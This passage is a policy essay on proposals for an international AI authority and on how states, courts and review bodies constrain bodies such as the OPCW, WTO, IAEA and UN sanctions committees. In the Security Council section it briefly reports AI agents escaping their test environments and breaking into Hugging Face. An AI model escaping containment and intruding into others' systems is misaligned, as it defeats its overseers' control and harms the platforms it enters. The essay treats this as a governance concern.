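No worldwide body can yet inspect, license or penalise AI developers, although governments discuss AI far more than they did. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records that 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The UN's own forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in July. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries taking part had never before joined any discussion of AI. These countries can speak in the Dialogue but cannot cast binding votes, so it adds nothing to either delegation or pooling.

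The clearest request for a new institution came on 21 September 2026, when leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that they did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

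The wording is cautious. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or publishing methods for others to use. An institution that convenes states after a system crosses a threshold would not decide how they should respond. The signatories also asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, but did not say who would make the testing mandatory. The proposed body therefore belongs on the second rung, and might reach the third if governments gave it access to laboratories.

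The Security Council met on 23 September, its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recommended systems for evaluation and verification, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

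France, which had convened the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report in Chinese, says Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, with international talks kept between governments and based on consensus. Because the United States and Russia both have a veto, their positions are enough to stop the Security Council from creating an authority, but they do not rule out smaller bargains. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, the kind of limited contract Hooghe and colleagues would expect from rivals.

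In the same month, President Trump brought together several American executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). That agreement is not on the ladder because it gives no power to any international body.

Macron's Paris Call followed on 9 November. The launch-day text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, lists nine countries, and two weeks later Macron put the number of heads of state and government at 18. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers committed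 to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training.

The Paris Call leaves authority with national governments and creates no international body to set standards. Companies are to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and those authorities oversee the companies. The closest it comes to an international institution is a promise to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help. The Dutch version lists verification among the urgent priorities and the Canadian one does not, but neither creates a body to carry it out.

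France, the United Kingdom and Japan had not signed the September text by 22 September, yet all three signed this one. There is only weak evidence that larger AI powers joined because the new text didn't propose an institution. France had just asked the Security Council for a global mechanism, and governments decline to sign statements for many reasons. The United States and China are on neither list of signatories.

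In the latest appeal, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common ways to verify risks and that accountability had to extend to companies, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The framework could reach the third rung if "independent oversight" included a right of entry. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so meeting the deadline will depend on his successor and on governments that have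 not accepted it.

### Which Leviathan each would be

The table places the main proposals on the ladder and compares each with Acemoglu and Robinson's types, considering only power over frontier AI. The last column is a judgment about bodies that mostly do not exist.

| Rung | Proposal or body | Who would make others comply | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing science | UN scientific panel | Nobody | Absent |
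| Setting standards | Paris Call | National regulators | Absent above the state |
| Setting standards, perhaps inspecting | Institution in the September call; Guterres's framework | National regulators; nobody yet named for states that refuse | Paper |
| Inspecting, then licensing | Agency in *Keep the Future Human* | Signatories, through national law and export controls | Paper at first, then capable |
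| Licensing, with penalties | *An International Agreement* | Member governments, through inspections, sanctions and visa bans | Capable; Despotic or Shackled depending on its checks |
| Sole frontier project | MAGIC | Members' moratorium, at least at first | Despotic unless outsiders can check it |

Calling the situation Absent means that no body has the power to enforce rules worldwide. This is no criticism of the UN panel or the Dialogue, which were not founded to regulate. The risk of a Paper Leviathan is greater at the next stage. States could create the institution that the September signatories wanted and give it a headquarters, a director and a list of standards, but no right to enter a laboratory. It would look like an authority, and governments could cite it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

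A Paper Leviathan can still be harsh towards those it reaches. An agency whose inspectors enter only where the host welcomes them or cannot easily refuse might supervise a university cluster in a small country very closely while knowing little about the largest American and Chinese data centres. Its capacity would then vary between members, and a single score for its power would hide this variation.

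The more powerful proposals are hard to classify for a different reason. Acemoglu and Robinson have one society in mind, but a coalition with export controls and sanctions would affect at least two. Its members would have some say in the rules, through votes or seats in the technical body, while countries outside would lose access to chips under rules they had not helped to write. The same authority could therefore be Shackled for its founders and Despotic for everyone else. Admitting more countries would reduce the problem but add vetoes, unless the founders agreed to pool decisions, and they might have kept the coalition small to avoid that.

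### Borrowed force

A sceptic could reply that none of these bodies would be a Leviathan, since each depends on states for force. Hobbes and Mann both treated force as essential to the state. Hooghe and colleagues agree that no coercive authority exists above states and conclude that international governance has to sustain itself.

An episode from June 2026 supports the sceptic. After a US export-control decision, Anthropic switched off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had lost access purely because of a domestic American decision, in which Europe had no say and against which it had no means of appeal. The US government, if anyone, was the Leviathan in this case. An international authority could not have given or reversed such an order without American cooperation.

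But the episode also shows that this kind of enforcement can require little violence. A government made a legal decision and a company turned off its own product. Few national rules are so easy to enforce, because few activities depend so heavily on a handful of firms that can cut off their customers remotely. The threat of force still backed the decision, since the company had reason to expect fines or prosecution if it refused. An international authority would need a similar threat, but the ordinary courts of the countries where the companies operate could provide it.

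Bodies inside a state also rely on force that others supply. A medicines regulator has no army and relies on the police and courts if a manufacturer defies it. The early American government relied on others on a large scale in 1794, when the troops it sent against a tax revolt were mostly militia from four states. The federal government still had power, because the law entitled the president to call on those militias and the states sent them.

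The sceptic should therefore argue only that an authority needs a dependable claim on somebody's force, so that its decisions take effect without new bargaining each time. This fits Hooghe and colleagues' description of governance as collective decisions made in the expectation of obedience. The computation limits in *Keep the Future Human* could meet this requirement within signatory countries, where they would have the force of national law. Sanctions would not meet it if each member decided case by case whether to join in. The institution in the September call would also fall short, because its only power after a dangerous development would be to call a meeting.

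An authority that relies on states to enforce its rulings has limited power over those states, even if they dependably enforce its rulings against others. A court in the Netherlands might reliably enforce a ruling against a Dutch company, but nobody could count on the American government to enforce one against itself. On present evidence, an international AI authority could become a Leviathan for companies and smaller states long before it became one for the United States or China. Chips that stopped working unless the authority regularly renewed their permits might narrow the gap, because the authority could then act against an owner without calling on police. But some government would first have to require manufacturers to build such chips, and the obvious candidates are the same few powers that host the industry.

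An AI authority that relies on governments to enforce its orders is also checked by them. They could refuse to do so if it abused its powers, but they could just as easily refuse to enforce justified orders against their allies.

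## Member states as the constraining side, and who stands behind them

Governments would start with far more power over an international AI authority than any other candidate for society's role. Few citizens have comparable power over their own state. Governments would write the authority's treaty, set its budget and choose its director. The authority's inspectors could enter a country only with that government's permission, and much of what they knew about AI companies would come from national agencies. Governments would also decide whether to enforce the authority's orders, and any government that disliked the arrangement could leave.

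Governments should also find it easier than citizens to act together. A handful of chip-making states would notice at once if one of them did nothing, and even 190 governments have full-time diplomats who meet year-round. The Swiss cantons and the American state conventions are precedents, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney has built a theory on states restraining one another. A government can also take its people's objections to officials those people could not vote out. If this is enough to keep the authority in check, there is no need to create a global society, because the authority's members are already organised.

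### Principals and agents

Political scientists usually analyse this kind of control as a relationship between principals and an agent. Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney set out a standard version in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). The principals, here the member states, grant an agent conditional authority, which they can take back. They may delegate because they want expertise or a referee that rivals will accept. The risk, known as agency slack, is that the agent may do less than its principals wanted or pursue its own aims, and it usually knows more about its work than they do. Principals can reduce the risk by writing detailed rules, demanding reports, screening candidates for the top posts, having one agent monitor another, and cutting the funds of an agent that disobeys.

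Member states can weaken an international body more easily than they can shackle it. They have to agree before they can give it new instructions. A director can exploit their disagreements, and a majority that wants reform may be unable to get it. But a large state can stop paying or turn inspectors away without anyone's consent.

The pressure can still produce real oversight. In 1994 the US Congress made part of its payments to the UN conditional on an independent internal inspector, and that July the General Assembly created the Office of Internal Oversight Services, a lasting check on UN officials. The same American law capped the US share of peacekeeping costs at 25%. The UN now assesses that share at 26.15%, and congressional researchers blame the gap for the build-up of peacekeeping debt, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). At the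 end of September 2026 the United States owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget.

An AI authority would complicate the theory because its principals, the member states, would also be the ones it regulated. A government suspected of running a forbidden training project would vote on the inspectors' budget. If it refused to let them in, it might be protecting its citizens' private data or hiding the project, and other states might not be able to tell which without an inspection. The record of existing bodies at least shows what tends to happen when states use the powers they have.

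### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that its members have destroyed their chemical weapons. Its first director-general was a Brazilian, José Bustani. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year before his term was due to end. Less than two years later the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale.

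*Judgment No. 2232* (2003) of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations, records what followed. In March 2002 the United States put a no-confidence motion to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and eighteen abstained, which fell short of the required two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions.

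Bustani has said that the real reason for his removal was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, under which his inspectors would have gone there before the 2003 invasion. He also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The judges did not rule on the threat, but they found that the Conference had acted "at the insistent request of the United States".

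The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no court could review. The tribunal disagreed, reasoning that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative act even if the highest political organ does it for political reasons. Heads of organisations serve fixed terms so that they can be independent. If member states could dismiss them at will, they would be vulnerable to every political change. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after the person had been able to put a defence to an independent body. It set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his salary up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury, for which he had requested a million. He had not asked for his job back, which a successor already held.

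The OPCW had the capacity that a Paper Leviathan lacks, and it went on to verify the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, finishing in 2023. Its director could also be controlled. But a director who can lose office over a vague loss of confidence lives under dominance in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense. Forty-eight governments did vote for the dismissal, and the judges assumed that most of them shared the American criticisms. Even so, the legal protection came fifteen months late and cost the member states very little, so the next director of any such body would have had good reason to avoid annoying its main contributor.

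The OPCW still depends on US funding. In November 2026 it was missing about 21 million euros, a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Its new head warned member states that the situation was precarious. The shortfall is trivial for a large government, but the organisation may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria because of it.

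### A court that one member emptied

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body was meant to make the final rulings in trade disputes between governments. It has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Member states fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment, and the United States has done so since 2016. By October 2019, the United States had rejected over a dozen proposals to fill vacancies and only three members were left, according to *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019). Two of those members' terms expired that December, and the body has been unable to hear new appeals since.

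The American complaint is worth taking seriously, because a court can exceed its mandate. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never negotiated, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. If that is right, the Appellate Body had considerable slack, and nobody had found an orderly way to correct it.

Blocking the appointments did not produce a better-controlled court, however. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, asked the other governments to start filling the seats, the group's 102nd attempt. The United States refused again, adding that it did not accept that the body should operate fully while members were still discussing reform. It had given a similar reason in April, when it said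 that members had not addressed its fundamental concerns, according to the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

The appeals stage is now a Paper Leviathan, with a treaty and a procedure but no one in its seven seats. Panels of first instance still hear cases, but a losing government can keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the empty court. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States itself lodged such an appeal in February, over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. At about the same time, the United States blocked the 95th proposal to fill the seats.

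A group of other members has partly worked around the problem by agreeing to use arbitration for appeals in disputes with one another. This restores some of the lost capacity without American consent, but it covers only governments that join, so it cannot help anyone with a complaint against the United States. The founders of an AI authority could avoid the same problem by letting a majority appoint judges or inspectors when consensus fails, provided the great powers would sign such a treaty.

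### Inspectors without money or access

The International Atomic Energy Agency has much more capacity than a Paper Leviathan. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But all of this work depends on governments to fund it and to give inspectors access.

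Many member states pay late. In June 2026 the European Union told the agency's board it was alarmed that the agency could cover operations only until mid-August (*Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). More than half of the members had not paid that year's contributions, so neglect must explain part of the problem. But the largest debts matter most. The United States and China together provide 45% of the budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations that calls the delays bullying. The agency was still carrying out inspections in September.

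A member more than two years in arrears loses its vote. The article credits this rule with preventing long defaults, but the rule does nothing about a state that pays several months late every year. The article also describes a less visible form of control, in which some governments hold down the regular budget and then pay extra for the programmes they consider vital. The extra money helps the agency do more, but it gives rich donors an influence over priorities that the treaty never granted them.

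Access is a harder problem. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November. The UN agency last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms. Under its own guidelines, the agency should check such material every month, but it has been unable to do so since the bombing. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began.

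The agency's members disagree about how to handle Iran. In June, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced a resolution on Iran's obligations (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Russia, supported by China and Iran, called the board's agenda item legally invalid (Ulyanov, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations*, 2026). In October, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, appealed to Iran at the Security Council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A month later, the four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

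The agency is now close to a Paper Leviathan in its dealings with Iran, with a legal right of access that it cannot use. Iran's government made the decision, and there is little sign that its people had any say in it, so this should not be counted as society restraining an overly powerful inspector.

Yet AI powers might repeat one of Iran's arguments. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It has also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that inspection data must stay confidential. A state that admits inspectors has to trust that other members will not use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. Governments might have the same fear about a register of their largest data centres' locations, especially if a rival had threatened to bomb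 the centres or steal the models inside.

### Unequal members

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty explicitly treats states unequally. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and requires its other members to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five submit only the civil facilities they volunteer. An AI authority would be similarly unequal if the two leading AI powers kept their frontier projects out of its reach while it inspected data centres in Chile or Kenya. Such an authority could not bind the strongest states but might still dominate everyone else.

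The powers that make states promising constraints all depend on size. The United States and China account for 42% of the UN's regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026), so a late payment from either affects the whole organisation. When a small country withholds its dues, little changes except its own voting rights. Large states can also leave more easily. The American government is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies, according to Legis1, and can presumably manage without them. A country without its own chip industry would lose far more by leaving a treaty that denied advanced chips to outsiders.

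Voting rules can formalise unequal power between states. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions alone because they need 85%. A government that needs an emergency loan may have to cut its spending on terms that its own vote can do almost nothing to change. Weighting votes in an AI authority by computing power would give the greatest influence to the states with the most to hide.

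Having many states on the same side is only a partial remedy. 132 governments want the Appellate Body restored but have not succeeded. Fewer than half of the states that took part in the Bustani vote supported his removal, but it passed because so many others abstained. Small states could still insist on a majority rule before joining a global AI authority.

This dispute has already started in AI policy. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies coordinate regulation, share advanced chips and restrict its adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that inspectors need to see into the places where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition, and that people expected to obey rules should have some part in writing them. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients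 of benefits the coalition might hand out. Ryan wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting standards, within a body broader than any single coalition.

That would give weaker states a real voice, but the rules might still not apply to the strongest. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers binding coordination on much of AI governance close to impossible at present, partly because geopolitical rivals cannot trust each other to keep to limits on military capabilities. It also notes that private companies, rather than states, increasingly control the most advanced models and computing power. Many governments would therefore lack the knowledge to judge whether an authority was overreaching. Chatham House expects that a crisis may make agreement possible by shortening the time for decisions and weakening vetoes. If so, governments might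 create the authority when they were least able to insist on limits to its power.

### The people behind a government

A government's veto adds to society's power only if its people have some control over the government. Without that control, a veto could still stop an AI authority from doing something harmful, and it might protect a country from foreign domination. But the rulers would decide which orders to resist, and they would have no particular reason to resist orders that threatened only their critics.

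*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the latest annual report from the V-Dem project, estimates that 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Only 7% lived in liberal democracies, a category that requires both fair elections and working checks by courts and legislatures. The report counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, so if each of these countries had one vote in an AI authority, the autocracies would have a narrow majority.

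The autocratic share depends heavily on how India is classified. Our World in Data, using V-Dem's categories, counts India's 1.4 billion people among those who have recently lost democratic rights. Counting India as a democracy would lower the autocratic share to about 57%. V-Dem relies on expert ratings, and some of the countries it calls autocracies hold contested elections that their rulers can lose, so their people may have more influence over foreign policy than the label suggests. Democratic governments, meanwhile, often negotiate treaties with little public attention.

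Averages across all people or all countries also reveal little about the states that would pay for an AI authority. Nord and colleagues also calculate their democracy index with more weight given to larger economies. On a scale from 0 to 1, this version peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by over 36%. China is near the bottom of the unweighted ranking. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over fifty years, although Nord and colleagues find its elections largely unaffected so far. The steepest American decline was in the score for the legislature's ability to constrain the president, which fell by a third in one year. Congress was once able to use UN funding to demand an inspector. If a president can stop payments or leave a treaty without effective opposition, the American veto belongs mainly to the president.

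Governments that are supposed to restrain an AI authority could become its allies, as Enkidu did with Gilgamesh. The authority and its member governments might quarrel over budgets and still agree on rules that give both more power over ordinary people.

### When a mandate strengthens the executive

Andrew Moravcsik argued in *Why the European Community Strengthens the State*, a 1994 working paper, that international cooperation tends to strengthen a country's executive against its other institutions. Ministers decide what to put on the agenda, know most about the negotiations and can present parliament with a finished bargain. They can also justify an unpopular measure as an international duty. This can happen even when the international body has no force of its own.

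Counter-terrorism is the clearest case. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze suspects' assets, tighten its borders and deny terrorists shelter. The resolution did not define terrorism. Governments had 90 days to report their progress to a new committee, whose first chairman, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, regarded monitoring human rights as outside its mandate. The Council did not declare until January 2003 that counter-terrorism measures had to comply with human rights law.

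Human Rights Watch, in *In the Name of Security* (2012), counted more than 140 governments that had passed or revised counter-terrorism laws since the attacks. Many of these laws defined terrorism broadly and allowed longer detention. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele has argued that the resolution helped executives expand their powers while weakening those of parliaments and courts. But we can't tell from the number of new laws how many the resolution caused. Governments feared attacks themselves, and the United States would have legislated without the resolution.

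India's parliament passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act in 2002. A new government repealed it in 2004 after complaints of abuse, though it moved parts of the law into an older statute. In December 2008, weeks after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai, parliament amended that statute to allow up to 180 days of detention before charge and to make bail much harder to get. It also added a preamble that cites Resolution 1373. The Mumbai attack was probably a sufficient cause by itself, so the resolution served mainly as a justification. It still helped the government, because critics of the law now had to argue against a binding international obligation as well as against ministers. The 2004 repeal shows that an election can reverse such a law, at least in part. In a country without competitive elections, the same obligation would strengthen the rulers, and voters would have no comparable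 way to reverse the law. Courts later reviewed some of the Council's sanctions, but by then governments had been using their new powers for years.

An AI treaty could shift the balance of power inside countries in much the same way. To locate chips and monitor their use, a government would compile a register of everyone who owned large amounts of computing power and what they did with it. Inspectors would use the register to find secret training runs, but the interior ministry might use it to find newspapers, universities or opposition groups that had their own AI systems and did not depend on a company friendly to the state. Officials could also turn a licensing rule against these groups by approving only loyal applicants.

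The danger grows as the rules become less precise. A list of data centres above a very high threshold would mostly cover a few rich companies and would be of limited use against dissidents. Bans on "dangerous" research, like the bans on terrorism, would let each government decide what the word meant. In a police state, the interviews and whistleblowers that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft relies on could become interrogations and informers. A government could tell foreign critics that in doing all this it was complying with the rules.

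Such a treaty could reduce these risks by defining offences narrowly, forbidding the use of inspection data for any other purpose, and requiring governments to report to their legislatures as well as to the authority. Resolution 1373, which passed in the first weeks of a crisis, had no such protections. But a government that ignored its own constitution would be unlikely to obey a clause about data use unless inspectors checked that too.

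### Outside rules that strengthen democracy

Moravcsik later helped make the case for the other side. *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), which he wrote with Robert Keohane and Stephen Macedo, argues that international bodies can improve democracy at home. It understands constitutional democracy as requiring majority rule, but also protection for minorities, limits on the power of special interests, and public debate based on decent information. International bodies can help with the last three even when they constrain the current majority. A trade agreement makes it easier for a government to resist an industry that wants a tariff at everyone else's expense. A human rights court gives a minority somewhere to appeal, and international panels of scientists can correct claims that politicians would otherwise repeat unchallenged.

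Keohane and colleagues accept that such bodies can also reduce public participation, so each has to be judged by its effects. Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi replied in *Multilateralism and Democracy* (2011) that international organisations are political too, and that special interests can capture them just as they capture parliaments. The disagreement is partly about where lobbies are strongest. An industry that has bought influence in one capital may find it harder to do so in fifty, but if a single office in Geneva decides for everyone, the industry needs to win over only that office.

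AI companies are a good example of the special interests Keohane and colleagues have in mind. A company can tell a government that strict safety rules will drive its investment abroad. Common international rules would weaken this threat, and voters might then get regulation they had wanted all along. Public findings from the UN's scientific panel could help legislators question both the companies and their own ministers. In these ways an AI authority could strengthen society inside its member states, which would make their governments better representatives.

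The argument is weaker for the countries where most people live, because Keohane and colleagues focus mainly on states that are already constitutional democracies. A trade rule helps a government that wants to resist a lobby, and a rights court helps a minority whose government obeys judges. Where neither condition holds, the international body would have to restrain the government itself. An AI authority might do this by inspecting state projects as strictly as private ones and publishing its findings on how governments use AI for surveillance. Citizens would then learn things about their rulers that the rulers had not chosen to disclose. But governments would have to agree to such inspections when they wrote the treaty, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to limit the authority to private companies.

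## Courts, treaty bodies and review panels as constraints

People whose own government will not restrain an international authority may still be able to go to court. A lawsuit needs only a claimant and a lawyer, so it avoids the collective action problem that weakens protest. A judge can also protect someone whom most voters would be happy to see punished.

A legal organ can check whether an authority's decisions comply with a treaty or basic rights, hear complaints from people the decisions harmed, demand reasons, and order a remedy such as cancellation or compensation. Few existing organs can do all of this to an international body. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, settles disputes only between states. The UN Human Rights Committee, a treaty body, hears complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted its procedure, and its findings are not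 legally binding.

The legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart suggested a way to fill this gap in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They observed that international bodies now do much of what national regulators do, such as setting technical standards or deciding who counts as a refugee. Domestic administrative law makes regulators publish their rules, consult the people affected, explain their decisions and submit to review. Kingsbury and colleagues found scattered versions of these duties above the state and called them global administrative law. This approach suits a world without a world state because nobody has to agree on a global constitution first. But it doesn't settle whom a body should answer to. A duty to consult everyone affected by a limit on AI training could in practice favour the companies that can send lawyers to every hearing.

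### Immunity and the cholera victims of Haiti

International organisations usually have immunity, so national courts cannot hear cases against them. A 1946 convention protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives that protection. Without such a rule, any member could use its own courts to seize an organisation's money or direct its work, and an AI company could ask friendly judges at home to stop every inspection. The convention also requires the UN to offer another way of settling private claims, but specifies no consequence if the UN fails to do so.

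In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti downstream of a camp of UN peacekeepers. The troops had come from Nepal, where the disease was spreading, and sewage from the camp had leaked into a river that people drank from. Nearly 10,000 people died. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but nobody ever set one up. In November 2011, lawyers sent the UN claims on behalf of some 5,000 victims, asking for compensation, an apology and clean water. Fifteen months later the UN replied that it could not receive the claims, because they would involve reviewing political and policy matters.

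The victims then sued in New York, where the American government supported the UN's immunity. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016. It held that the UN keeps its immunity even if it has offered claimants no other way to settle their claims. No court ever considered whether the UN had been negligent.

Public pressure achieved a little more. Philip Alston, an independent expert who reported to the UN on extreme poverty, condemned the UN's legal position that year, and in December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised for its role. Ban also announced a plan of about $400 million, but it relied on voluntary donations, and governments gave only a small fraction.

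States don't have to give an AI authority such broad immunity. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private lending arm, has only the immunity of a foreign government, which does not cover most commercial activity. The Indian villagers who had sued it over a coal power plant it financed still lost, because lower courts found that the case was mainly about conduct in India. The ruling did not affect the UN's immunity, which comes from its own convention. As a compromise, an AI treaty could shield the authority from national courts but let one international tribunal hear claims and award compensation.

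### How Yassin Kadi got round the UN's immunity

Immunity protects an organisation but not the governments that carry out its orders. On 19 October 2001 a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, on a list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Every UN member had to freeze his money. Nobody gave him a hearing or showed him any evidence. The EU copied the list into its own regulation, and Kadi asked the European courts to annul it.

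The first court to hear the case ruled against Kadi in 2005, reasoning that the UN Charter takes priority over European law. It would check only for breaches of *jus cogens*, the few rules that no treaty can override. The EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, reversed this decision three years later in a ruling summarised in its *Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat’s funds* (2008). The judges reviewed only the European regulation, and said that annulling it would not challenge the primacy of the UN resolution in international law. They found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, effective judicial review and property.

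The court made concessions to security. A freeze is useless if its target has time to move the money, so the EU did not have to warn Kadi or hear him beforehand. It did have to tell him its reasons as soon as possible afterwards. The judges also kept the freeze in place for up to three months, because it might still prove justified.

Shortly after the ruling, the UN committee let Kadi see a summary of its reasons, as Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K’s trial* recounts. Kadi replied, but the European Commission kept him on the list. According to Carter-Ruck's *Sheikh Yassin Abdullah Kadi Press Release 18 July 2013* (2013), a lower court annulled that decision too, because the EU had not disclosed the underlying evidence.

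The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and lost in July 2013. Most of the reasons for listing Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, as the case note *Commission v. Kadi* explains, but nobody produced evidence for them when he challenged them. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the Commission had no evidence to produce because it had only the UN's summary. One of the court's advisers had recommended a lighter check on UN decisions, but the judges went through the reasons one by one.

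By then the UN had taken Kadi off its list, in October 2012, after eleven years. The European rulings protected him only in Europe, and in March 2012 an American federal court rejected his challenge to a separate US listing.

The UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a married couple in Belgium, in January 2003 after the Belgian government supplied their names. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered the government to request their removal. It did, but other states on the sanctions committee objected. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee, a treaty body, found that Belgium had violated the couple's freedom of movement and harmed their reputation. The treaty body had no power over the Security Council and could only tell Belgium to keep trying to get them removed. The sanctions committee removed them in July 2009.

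### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi ruling, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests from people who wanted to be removed from its sanctions list. Initially, any one of the fifteen governments on the sanctions committee could keep a name on the list, whatever the Ombudsperson found. Since a 2011 resolution, a name comes off after a fixed period if the Ombudsperson recommends it, unless all fifteen governments want to keep it or the matter goes to the full Council. One government's objection is therefore no longer enough to keep a name on the list, although it can still keep the WTO's Appellate Body empty.

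According to the United Nations' *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025), the Ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 delisting requests by 28 March 2025, and 105 had gone through the full procedure. The committee refused 33 and granted 72, which took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. The 69% success rate doesn't show how many of the original listings were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and because the Ombudsperson asks whether there are grounds for a listing now, so someone who has left a terrorist group can succeed.

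The procedure is faster than Kadi's litigation, but still slow. Lionel Dumont's request reached the committee on 28 December 2023, and the committee removed his name on 21 February 2025, almost fourteen months later. Gathering information took six months, and discussions and drafting took another four.

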